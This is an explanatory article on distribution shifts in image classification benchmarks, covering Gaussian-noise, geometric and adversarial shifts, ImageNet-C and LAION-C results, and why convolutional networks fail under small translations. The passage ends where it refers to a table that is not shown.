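# Adversarial, image-transformation and Gaussian-noise shifts in image classification benchmarks

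## What is a distribution shift, and which ones are made for images?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "the digit 7". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it gives the right label for most images in a large labelled collection, the training set. Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly, on a second labelled collection kept out of training, the test set.

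A distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it later receives. A shift can make a classifier less accurate without any outward sign, because it keeps returning labels even when more of them are wrong. Waiting for shifts to occur is slow, so researchers often create them by altering ordinary test sets. They add random noise to the pixels, or rotate, move and enlarge the picture, or make small changes computed to cause errors. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) tested all three kinds in *Failing Loudly*, and several later studies have reused their list.

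Any test score relies on the assumption that the test images are independent draws from the same probability distribution as the training images. *MAGDiff* (2023), a paper on shift detection, includes this in its definition of test accuracy. The assumption is easy to break, even by accident. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and probably the field's most familiar benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the official training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The difference does not seem to reduce accuracy.

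### Covariate, label and concept shift

An image x and its correct label y follow a distribution p(x, y) in the training data and q(x, y) in the later data. Each distribution can be factored in two ways. For example, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how common each image is and p(y|x) is the rule that gives its label. It also equals p(y) p(x|y), where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x|y) is what images of that class look like. The standard kinds of shift each change one factor and keep the other factor in the same product fixed.

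- **Covariate shift:** q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). The images change and the rule stays. ("Covariates" is the statistician's word for inputs.) A classifier that learned cats and dogs from daylight photographs now receives photographs from dusk. The dogs are still dogs.
- **Label shift:** q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). The classes become more or less common, but each looks as it did. A digit reader that learned from equal numbers of all ten digits goes to work on price tags, which are full of nines.
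- **Concept shift:** q(x, y) = p(x) q(y|x). The images stay and the rule changes. A clothing shop decides that ankle boots now count as shoes, so the same photograph has a new correct answer.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) uses concept shift in this pure form, with p(x) fixed, so nobody can detect the shift from the images alone. Label shift can be visible in the images because p(x) is an average over the classes, weighted by how common each class is. For example, a set of digit images with most of the zeros removed contains fewer round shapes.

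Papers use these terms differently. *Failing Conceptually* (2021) uses "concept shift" to mean a change in how common an attribute is, such as removing every red object from the test set. Under the definitions above, that is a covariate shift, as long as colour is not what the model has to predict.

### Three ways to alter an image

MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels in 8-bit greyscale, so each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) and other successor datasets use the same format as MNIST.

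**Gaussian-noise shift** replaces an image x with x + n, where every entry of n is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Values that fall outside the legal range are usually clipped. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), which tests vision-language models (models that take an image and text and answer in text), adds separate noise to each pixel and colour channel, then clips the result to 0–255. Most of an MNIST image is black background at 0, where clipping removes the negative noise and keeps the positive noise. At σ = 100, this raises the average background pixel from 0 to about 40, so the image becomes greyer as well as grainier.

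**Image-transformation shift** moves the content of the image. A rotation, a translation (a sideways or vertical move) and a zoom combine into one map T from old positions to new ones. The new image is x′(u) = x(T⁻¹(u)), so each position u takes its value from position T⁻¹(u) in the old image x. Because T⁻¹(u) usually falls between pixels, a common method is bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. As a result, a rotated digit is also slightly blurred.

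**Adversarial shift** adds a change r, computed to make a particular classifier err, with its size limited by ‖r‖ ≤ ε. The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, means little without the norm used to measure size. With the maximum norm, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An adversarial test set targets one model, though it may also cause errors in others, whereas one noisy test set can be used for every model because noise and rotation do not depend on the classifier.

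Experimenters often alter only part of the test set. If p′(x, y) is the distribution of altered images with their labels, the shifted test set follows the mixture

q(x, y) = (1 − δ) p(x, y) + δ p′(x, y),

where δ is the affected fraction, the share of images that the program alters. Intensity, meaning how strongly it alters each of them, sits inside p′. Accuracy mixes in the same proportions. If a is clean accuracy (accuracy on the unaltered test set) and a′ is accuracy on altered images, the expected result is (1 − δ)a + δa′. So a single accuracy figure cannot tell a few badly damaged images from many lightly damaged ones, and a benchmark has to report both settings.

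### The *Failing Loudly* settings

Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes. They left the training images alone and altered only test images, with δ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The noise and image-transformation shifts came in three intensities:

| Setting | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation σ | 1 | 10 | 100 |
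| Rotation, degrees | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Translation, share of image width and height | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Zoom in | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The image shift applies random rotations, translations and zooms together, so a "large" shift can turn, move and enlarge the same picture. The figures are probably limits on how far each random change can go. The study created the adversarial shift with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), at one setting.

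The study also includes a label shift called knock-out, which removes a share δ of the images in class 0 (the zeros, in MNIST). Here δ is the share of that class deleted, not the share of images altered. Two further conditions combine shifts. In one, half the images get the medium transformation while the knock-out share varies. In the other, only class 0 remains, and the medium transformation is applied to a varying share of its images. The study used the ten conditions in total to see whether a statistical test could detect each shift without labels.

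*Failing Loudly* gives no pixel scale for σ, which matters because noise of σ = 1 is invisible on a 0–255 scale but severe on a 0–1 scale. The 0–255 scale is much more likely. The study's best detector flagged the σ = 1 noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 test images, which would be very strange if the noise were as large as the whole range from black to white. On a 0–255 scale, the three noise settings are about 0.4%, 4% and 39% of the range. Mismatched scales are common in this work. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) used Fashion-MNIST images (28 × 28 pictures of clothes) with values from 0 to 1, but its corruption library expected values from 0 to 255 and images of at least 32 × 32 pixels. The images had to be padded, converted, corrupted, cropped and converted back.

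Later studies used the same kinds of shift with different settings. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, applied them to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set aside 1,000 of its 50,000 validation images to alter, and repeated this over 15 random splits. They added noise with σ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and rotated images by 5, 10, 20 and 25 degrees, much less than the earlier 90. They also zoomed out instead of in, with settings of 90%, 70% and 50%. For adversarial images they ran FGSM at four budgets from 0.00007 to 0.0005, and a ten-step method, projected gradient descent (PGD), at 0.0001. The weakest noise in *Failing Loudly* and the strongest noise here both have σ = 1, so the two studies almost certainly measure pixels on different scales, and comparing the raw numbers would give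 the wrong order of difficulty.

*MAGDiff* uses six shift intensities and δ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and includes a shear (a slanting of the picture) among its transformations. Its researchers chose the intensities so that the weakest shifts would be nearly undetectable and the strongest very easy to detect. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but the levels don't reflect how noisy or crooked real images tend to be. *Failing Conceptually* keeps σ at 1, 10 and 100 and adds shears and mirror flips. Pullu and colleagues reran the original protocol on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2026, so the original list of shifts is still in use.

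### When the old label still fits

These alterations are usually called covariate shifts, but none of the methods for making them guarantees that p(y|x) stays the same. The program changes the image and keeps the old label, so the result is a covariate shift only if that label is still correct for the new image. Heavily altered images may never occur in the original data, in which case the data cannot determine their correct labels. In practice, the correct label has to be the one a careful person would give the image.

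*No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) enriched its MNIST training set by moving digits at random by up to 2 pixels. Some digits sit so close to the edge that a longer move could cut off a piece and effectively change the class. For example, a 7 without its top bar is more or less a 1. The small translation in *Failing Loudly* stays within the 2-pixel limit, moving a 28-pixel image by at most 1.4 pixels, but the medium one can reach 5.6 pixels and the large one 11.2.

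Rotation can make an image's label ambiguous. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Limiting rotations to 90 degrees does not fully solve the problem, because a 6 rotated 90 degrees clockwise looks nearly the same as a 9 rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. If the benchmark contains both, what is effectively the same image has two different labels, and no classifier can get both right.

Heavy noise can make a label ambiguous by hiding the details that determine it. A 3 and an 8 differ by a couple of short strokes, and once noise hides those, the image could be either digit. MNIST digits probably stay more recognizable at σ = 100 than CIFAR-10 photographs do, because white on black has about as much contrast as an image can have. Surprisingly, adversarial changes are the most likely of the three shifts to preserve labels, provided the budget is small enough that a person would hardly notice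 the change. With a large enough budget, the adversary could draw a different digit.

If a shift makes some labels wrong, that affects an accuracy score but not a detector that compares images without using labels. At the strongest settings, some of the lost accuracy may come from images that have no single right label.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

All the shifts so far are synthetic, meaning that a program makes them by altering existing test images. A natural shift comes from collecting new, unaltered images in another way or place. Rabanser and colleagues included a few natural shifts. One goes from MNIST to USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits. Another uses COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, with views from 0 to 175 degrees as the source and 180 to 355 degrees as the target. They also describe rotations and zooms of existing images as "more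 natural shifts", but those are synthetic by the definition here. Bar-Shalom and colleagues included two sets of unaltered images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, alongside their noise and rotations.

Synthetic shifts are popular because a few lines of code can produce them and the altered images keep their original labels. Other laboratories can reproduce them from a short list of settings, and experimenters can increase the intensity until a model fails. The shifted and unshifted images also differ only in the alteration. With new photographs, the camera, lighting, mix of objects and labellers may all have changed together, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop in accuracy.

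The weak point of these shifts is realism. Some benchmark designers try to tie their alterations to physical causes. *MNIST-C* (2019), a set of 15 corruptions chosen from 31 candidates, includes rotation, translation and scaling because a badly set-up camera might produce them. This is a reason to include each alteration, but it does not show that a camera in use would produce them in these amounts. *Clustering and Token Denoising* describes its own alterations as controlled corruptions, not a comprehensive simulation of real-world shifts.

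### An example with 1,000 digits

Take 1,000 MNIST test images, around 100 of each digit, and choose 500 at random. For each of the 500, draw an angle. *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (2020) has a convenient recipe for rotated MNIST: every angle between −90 and 90 degrees is equally likely, and bilinear interpolation fills in the new pixels. Keep each label as it was and put the 500 back among the others. The affected fraction δ is 0.5, and the intensity is the 90-degree limit. No image has left the set, so the class proportions are exactly what they were and there is no label shift. (Deleting half the zeros instead would take their share from about 10% to 5.3%, with every surviving image untouched.)

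Suppose the classifier gets 98.6% of unaltered digits right, as the simple network in *MAGDiff* did, and 80% of rotated ones, a figure chosen for illustration. It then labels 493 + 400 = 893 of the 1,000 images correctly, for an accuracy of 89.3%. If the program had rotated only 100 of the images, accuracy would have been 96.7%, and if it had rotated all of them, accuracy would have been 80%. But a gentler rotation of all 1,000 images could also give an accuracy of 89.3%.

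About 100 of the 500 rotated images are sixes or nines. Roughly a sixth of those, about 17 images, end up within 15 degrees of the rotation limit, where a 6 and a 9 are hard to tell apart. If the classifier got all of them wrong, they would account for only 1.7 of the 9.3 percentage points lost.

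## How much does Gaussian noise hurt image classifiers?

The damage depends on the strength of the noise and how recent the classifier is. In 2019, a standard network that correctly labelled 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs got only about 29% right, averaged over five strengths of Gaussian noise. The best models of 2025 lose far less accuracy. It is less clear what this improvement means, because newer models learn from enormous collections of web images, some of which are already noisy.

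### What noise does to a picture

With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the clipped Gaussian noise described earlier turns a value xᵢ into

x̃ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + εᵢ), with εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

*ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a noise-resistant network design, uses this formula and then rounds each result down to one of the 256 values of an ordinary image file. It uses nine noise strengths, from σ = 0.08 to σ = 1.20. The first five are the settings of ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark. The table shows those five and the strongest, with the share of mid-grey values that each turns fully black or white.

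| σ on the 0–1 scale | σ on the 0–255 scale | Mid-grey values turned black or white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 20 | almost none |
| 0.12 | 31 | almost none |
| 0.18 | 46 | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 66 | 5% |
| 0.38 | 97 | 19% |
| 1.20 | 306 | 68% |

At ImageNet-C's mildest level of Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.08 on a 0–1 pixel scale), a photograph looks like one taken on a phone in a dark room. At the harshest level (0.38), coloured speckle covers everything, though a large object is usually still recognizable. *Failing Loudly* uses settings of 1, 10 and 100, almost certainly on the 0–255 scale. The first two are weaker than ImageNet-C's mildest level, and the third is slightly stronger than its harshest.

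Noise destroys fine detail first. Because each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours', averaging a block of k × k pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by k. At σ = 97 levels, the average of an 8 × 8 block is off by only about 12 levels. A dark dog against a bright sky, 100 levels apart over thousands of pixels, survives that easily. Now take two neighbouring pixels in the dog's fur that differ by 10 levels. Even the mildest ImageNet-C noise reverses which of them is brighter about 36% of the time, and the harshest does so 47% of the time, which is nearly a coin toss. (These figures ignore clipping, which also flattens the contrast a little at the strong end.)

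Gaussian noise hurts networks that rely on texture, because it obscures texture but leaves outlines visible. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, for example, and fur is a good clue to the breed in a clean photograph. Training on clean photographs doesn't push a network to rely more on a dog's outline than on its fur.

### ImageNet-C and its error score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs:

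- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Gaussian noise imitates the noise in images taken in low light. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons by replacing each pixel value xᵢ, scaled from 0 to 1, with a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean c·xᵢ, divided by c. At the harshest setting, c = 3, even a white pixel receives only three photons on average. Impulse noise imitates bit errors by setting scattered values to their minimum or maximum, 27% of them at the harshest setting.

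Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy ones also have slight compression artifacts. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it.

To score a model f on corruption c, they add up its error rates E over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

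CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for f) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. Lower is better. An mCE of 50 means a classifier makes roughly half as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets half the images wrong.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network and the usual baseline at the time, has a CE of 80 on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error on that noise is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's is 0.80 × 88.6, or about 71%, compared with 23.9% on clean images. ResNet-50's 15 CE scores average to an mCE of 76.7.

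Noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 47 percentage points. It lowered AlexNet's by 45, from a clean error rate of 43.5%. ResNet-50's loss was therefore 104% of AlexNet's, a relative corruption error of 104, so by this measure the newer network was slightly less robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet had improved accuracy but hardly changed robustness itself. The comparison somewhat favors AlexNet, because its accuracy could not fall much below the 11% it reached under noise.

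Much fainter Gaussian noise also changed networks' answers. In ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that measures how often a network's top answer changes under tiny amounts of noise, AlexNet's changed about 24% of the time and ResNet-50's about 14%. In earlier experiments cited in the same paper, one group fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with impulse noise, and another found that people recognized noisy images better than networks did, even after the networks had been trained on noise.

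Several of their results fit the texture explanation. Training ResNet-50 on a mix of ordinary photographs and copies repainted in other styles, which makes texture a less reliable clue, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Multigrid networks, which process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side, clearly beat ResNets on noise despite slightly worse clean accuracy. Perhaps most tellingly, running a denoising program on the images before classification worsened the mCE to 82.1, probably because the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise. These results don't completely isolate the effect of texture (repainted images also add variety to the training set, for example), but together they make a decent case for the explanation.

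*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured how corruption affects CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned web images. CLIP turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and picks the class whose text description has the most similar embedding. As corruption becomes more severe, the embeddings of all images move closer together, whether or not the images belong to the same class. Across 76 conditions of a corrupted 100-class dataset, the spread between the classes' average embeddings had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

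Their simplified model, with two classes, gives a formula for that spread:

V = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d + s²(‖δ‖² + n)).

Here μ is the signal that separates the classes, d is other content such as backgrounds, and s is the severity. The corruption adds a fixed component δ to every image, plus a random part of size n. Since every embedding has the same length, anything the corruption adds leaves less room for the rest. For example, if ‖μ‖² and d are both 1 and ‖δ‖² + n is 2, V falls from 0.5 without corruption to 0.25 at s = 1 and 0.1 at s = 2. The formula covers corruption in general, so it explains why classes become hard to tell apart but not why noise in particular harms some networks more than others.

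### Noise scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the benchmark's own measure, mCE, have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for Meta's image model of that name, 22.7 for PEcore, 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. If DINOv3 does as well on Gaussian noise as on the average corruption, it gets about 17% of noisy images wrong, against 11.6% of clean ones. The comparison with ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 slightly favors the newer models, because they work on larger versions of the images.

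An average over five severities also understates the loss of accuracy at the highest one. *IMSE* (2026), a paper on adapting models during testing, reports accuracies at severity 5 for ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another). The rows differ only in the network's initial training.

| Initial training | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Brightness |
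|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 46.9% | 47.6% | 46.9% | 76.1% |
| Filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 77.7% |
| Matching images to captions (CLIP) | 35.2% | 36.6% | 38.7% | 76.6% |

All three versions are about equally accurate under a severe change in brightness, so the gaps on noise are unlikely to come from a general difference in ability. Even the best version gets more than 40% of the noisy images wrong. But the noisy images still contain some useful information that the networks miss. The method in *IMSE*, which adjusts the network on unlabelled test images as they arrive, raises the CLIP version's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 35.2% to 55.5%.

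Milder noise does much less harm. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages accuracy over a range of noise strengths chosen to match realistic photo editing. On ImageNet, a larger CLIP model fell from 68.4% to 66.0%, and a classifier built on DINOv2 fell from 86.6% to 85.7%. On photographs of 101 dishes, the losses were bigger, at 5.4 and 4.4 points respectively, perhaps because dishes differ more in texture than in outline. CLIP can therefore lose about 2 points to noise in one test and misclassify two thirds of noisy images in another, depending on σ and the CLIP model used.

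### LAION-C: distortions the web doesn't contain

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a good ImageNet-C score is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model can handle unfamiliar image corruptions. The benchmark was a fair test for networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. Web-scale models are trained on collections such as LAION, which holds captioned images scraped from the web with little filtering, including many that are grainy, blurred or badly compressed. A model that classifies noisy images well may therefore do so because it was trained on similar ones.

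They offer three pieces of evidence. They searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found images with similar damage. This shows that LAION contains such images, but not how many or how strong their noise is.

The LAION-C paper next cites the pattern of scores as evidence. Strong models score close together near the top on a version of ImageNet-C reduced to 16 broad classes, but their scores spread out widely on the paper's new benchmark, LAION-C. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a benchmark can be difficult without being novel. The team tested a pool of distortions, chose ones that were hard for models, and set the top intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Raising σ to 1.20 would make plain Gaussian noise very hard too.

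For the last piece they computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two image collections through the features that a network extracts from them. If the features have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the distance is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

Measured with features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION is about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to LAION-C, so the LAION-C images are less similar to web images by this measure. But a strong distortion would increase the distance whether or not a model had been trained on it, and part of each distance must come from the underlying photographs. The distance from LAION to clean ImageNet would therefore be a useful baseline.

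LAION-C has 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Applying six distortions at five intensities each produces 131,040 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models but ran every analysis on only 16. The table gives average accuracy over the five intensities. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person |
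|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | Slides blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
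| Geometric shapes | Scatters 150 to 1,000 shapes over the image | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

### People against models

The human figures come from a laboratory experiment with 19 students. The researchers dropped a twentieth student's data because of extreme tiredness. Each student sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They practised beforehand on other distortions, so the ones in the test were new to them, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Each student completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400.

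Across all six distortions, the best model, a large transformer called EVA-G, averaged 67.5%. The best human figure was 55.2%, and the average human figure was 47.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. Two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored between the average and best human figures.

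The models lead overall, but only because of three of the six distortions. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, people and models score about the same. Two of the other three distortions cover the object. At the top intensity, shapes hide about 93% of it and stickers about 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely on bits of visible background, such as water around a hidden boat. That is a useful skill, but somewhat different from recognizing a damaged object. Each person seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" figure of 55.2% averages the top scores of different people and is harder to beat than any one student's score.

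Models and people also fail on different images. The researchers measured this with error consistency, κ = (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and q is how often that would happen by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is about 0.38. Most pairings of a model with the human answers fell between 0 and 0.45, much as in studies of older networks, so the models' mistakes have not become more human even though their accuracy has caught up with people's.

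A low score on LAION-C could also mean that the distortion erased the object. To check, Li and colleagues trained one large model on 336,000 images with these exact distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so those images still contain plenty of usable signal. The figures for shapes are less reliable. The paper gives the model's accuracy on shapes before this training as 64.4% in one place, but the scores it reports elsewhere for the five intensities average only about 12%. This discrepancy matters because the models' largest lead over people is on shapes.

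LAION-C also contains no Gaussian noise, so we can't tell from its laboratory results whether models now handle noise better than people, who were ahead in the older experiments.

### Exposure or robustness?

Of the three ViT-Base versions, the CLIP version was the worst on all three kinds of noise, even though CLIP-style training normally uses hundreds of millions of web images or more. Exposure to web images therefore clearly isn't enough to produce good noise scores, and it doesn't seem to be the main reason for them. It might still matter at lower noise strengths, since few people upload pictures with noise as heavy as severity 5.

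The amount of training data also doesn't easily explain the ranking on LAION-C. The two leading models, EVA-G and EVA02-L, did their initial training on about 30 and 38 million images, yet they beat the best model that started from LAION's two billion by about 10 points. However, EVA models learn partly by imitating the features of a CLIP-type model, so they indirectly inherit something from web-scale data. Their training also hides patches of each image, which is somewhat like covering it with stickers, so a distortion that is absent from the web can still resemble something in the training method.

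Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall's τ of 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs were in the same order on both, ignoring ties. This agreement suggests that ImageNet-C scores reflect more than practice with its corruptions, since they also predict performance on LAION-C's unfamiliar ones. Some of the agreement presumably reflects general ability, because models that are better at clean photographs tend to be better at most things.

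Exposure to noisy training images probably explains part of the progress on noise, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it explains most of it. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same web collection, after removing the noisy images from one copy's data and an equal number of clean images from the other's. If the first copy did worse on noisy images but equally well on clean ones, exposure would be the cause. Sorting the removed images by noise strength would make the test more informative, because a model that depends on exposure should fail abruptly at noise levels beyond those in its training data, whereas a robust model's accuracy should decline gradually.

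Training web-scale models twice is expensive. A cheaper approach would match Gaussian noise with an unfamiliar distortion that is equally hard for an older, ImageNet-only network, then compare how much web-scale models improve on each. Similar gains would suggest robustness, while a much larger gain on noise would suggest that the models had seen noise in training. The matching could instead use human accuracy, which doesn't depend on a training set. Li and colleagues have already measured human accuracy on their six distortions at every intensity, so only the same experiment with Gaussian noise remains to be done.

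## Why do small rotations, translations and zooms cause errors?

Rotating a photograph of a dog by 10 degrees leaves the dog easy to recognise, but it changes almost every pixel value that a classifier receives, which can cause errors. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that labelled 93% of unaltered photographs correctly. Random rotations of up to 30 degrees, combined with translations of up to 3 pixels, cut accuracy to 61%. When a program searched within the same limits for the worst rotation and translation for each photograph, accuracy fell to 3%.

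Small rotations, translations and zooms cause errors partly because moving a picture on a pixel grid also blurs it, crops it and leaves gaps at its edges. The other causes lie in the networks, which discard positions as they process an image and are trained mostly on photographs of upright, centred objects.

### How a picture moves on a grid

Put the origin at the centre of the image, and let θ be the angle of rotation, s the zoom factor and (a, b) the translation in pixels. A point at (u, v) moves to

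u′ = s(u cos θ − v sin θ) + a

v′ = s(u sin θ + v cos θ) + b.

Engstrom and colleagues use this map with s = 1 (no zoom). To build the new image, a program applies the inverse map, which subtracts the translation, rotates by −θ and divides by s.

Of the three transformations, only translation moves every pixel by the same amount. A rotation by angle θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2), so turning an MNIST digit by 10 degrees shifts the corner pixels by about 3.3 pixels and the central ones hardly at all. A zoom by a factor s moves the same point by |s − 1|r. A network whose predictions never changed under translation could therefore still fail on rotated and zoomed images.

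The averaging in bilinear interpolation can erase fine detail. Suppose a row of fine stripes has the pixel values 0, 100, 0, 100. Moving the row by a whole pixel preserves the stripes, but moving it by half a pixel averages each neighboring pair to 50, which erases them. In this example the smaller movement does more damage, and it removes the same fine texture that noise hides.

Rotating, translating or zooming out also leaves empty areas at the edges of an image. The program usually fills them with black or a mirror image of the picture, and the choice affects a network's accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on randomly moved images with black borders. Its worst-case accuracy was 60% on test images with black borders but only 41% with mirrored borders. A network trained with mirrored borders scored 54% on mirrored borders and 41% on black, because both networks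 had partly learned what the filled areas look like.

Many movements also push part of the picture out of the frame. The large zoom in *Failing Loudly*, if read as a factor of 1.4, removes about half of the picture's area. But cropping explains at most a small part of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black margin around each image before moving it, which kept everything in the frame, and training networks on images with margins. On ImageNet, accuracy under random movements was lower with margins than without, at 47% instead of 63%. On CIFAR-10 it was higher, at 70% instead of 61%, but still far below the 92% for unmoved images.

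### Downsampling breaks translation invariance

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each spot matches. When the image moves one pixel to the left, the map of matches does too. If the network kept every position and then added up each map, the total would be the same wherever the match was, so translations wouldn't affect it. But to save computation, the network downsamples at several stages, keeping only about every second value, so a translation can change the output.

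*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) illustrates the problem with a signal of seven positions. A filter matches at position 4, or at position 3 if the input shifts one step left. Downsampling keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The table adds the simplest case, with no blurring, to the paper's example.

| Step | Match at position 4 | Match at position 3 | Totals |
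|---|---|---|---|
| Full signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Downsample directly | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Blur the full signal instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Downsample the blurred signal | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

With direct downsampling, the feature disappears in one case and survives in the other, although the input moved by only one step. Engineers call this distortion aliasing. It occurs when samples are too far apart to represent fine detail correctly. According to the sampling theorem, the sampling frequency has to be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal to avoid aliasing. Blurring removes the high frequencies, so the totals agree again at 8. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting low values to zero, and in the last row that step makes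 the totals differ again. Blurring before each downsampling step therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the output stays the same when the input shifts.

Each downsampling layer multiplies the effect of the earlier ones. By its last layers, InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in the study, keeps about one position in 60 along each axis. Exact invariance then holds only for translations by multiples of 60 pixels along each axis, which are 1 in 3,600 of all possible translations.

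Vision transformers are also sensitive to small translations, because shifting an image by one pixel changes the content of every patch. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted photographs horizontally and found that DINOv2's confidence in the correct label rose and fell as the image moved. They attribute this oscillation to the model's non-overlapping patches.

### What one pixel can change

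To test how often this matters, Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and counted how often a network's top answer changed. In one version, they cropped each photograph, much as ordinary training does, and moved the crop window. The answer changed for 5% to 14% of photographs across three common convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121. In another version, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and moved it on a black background, and the answer changed for 11% to 29%. Not every change is a new error, since the network may replace one wrong label with another or with the right one. But the shifts weren't chosen to cause errors, and people can't see the difference between the two images.

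The shrunken pictures probably caused more trouble because they look unlike the training set. For example, nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers appear in centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss checked this by scoring how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel move almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with ordinary cropping. The networks had learned from training to ignore small movements in familiar-looking pictures, but not in pictures in general.

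Larger and more varied training sets should then help. Shifman and Weiss tested this on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stays fully visible after every movement, and moved the frame by one pixel, so that one row or column of the real scene left and another entered. Their main result is that this changes the representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image, in about 40% of cases. They counted the worst one-pixel movement, and treated a representation as changed if its nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class became a different image. Both choices are strict, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

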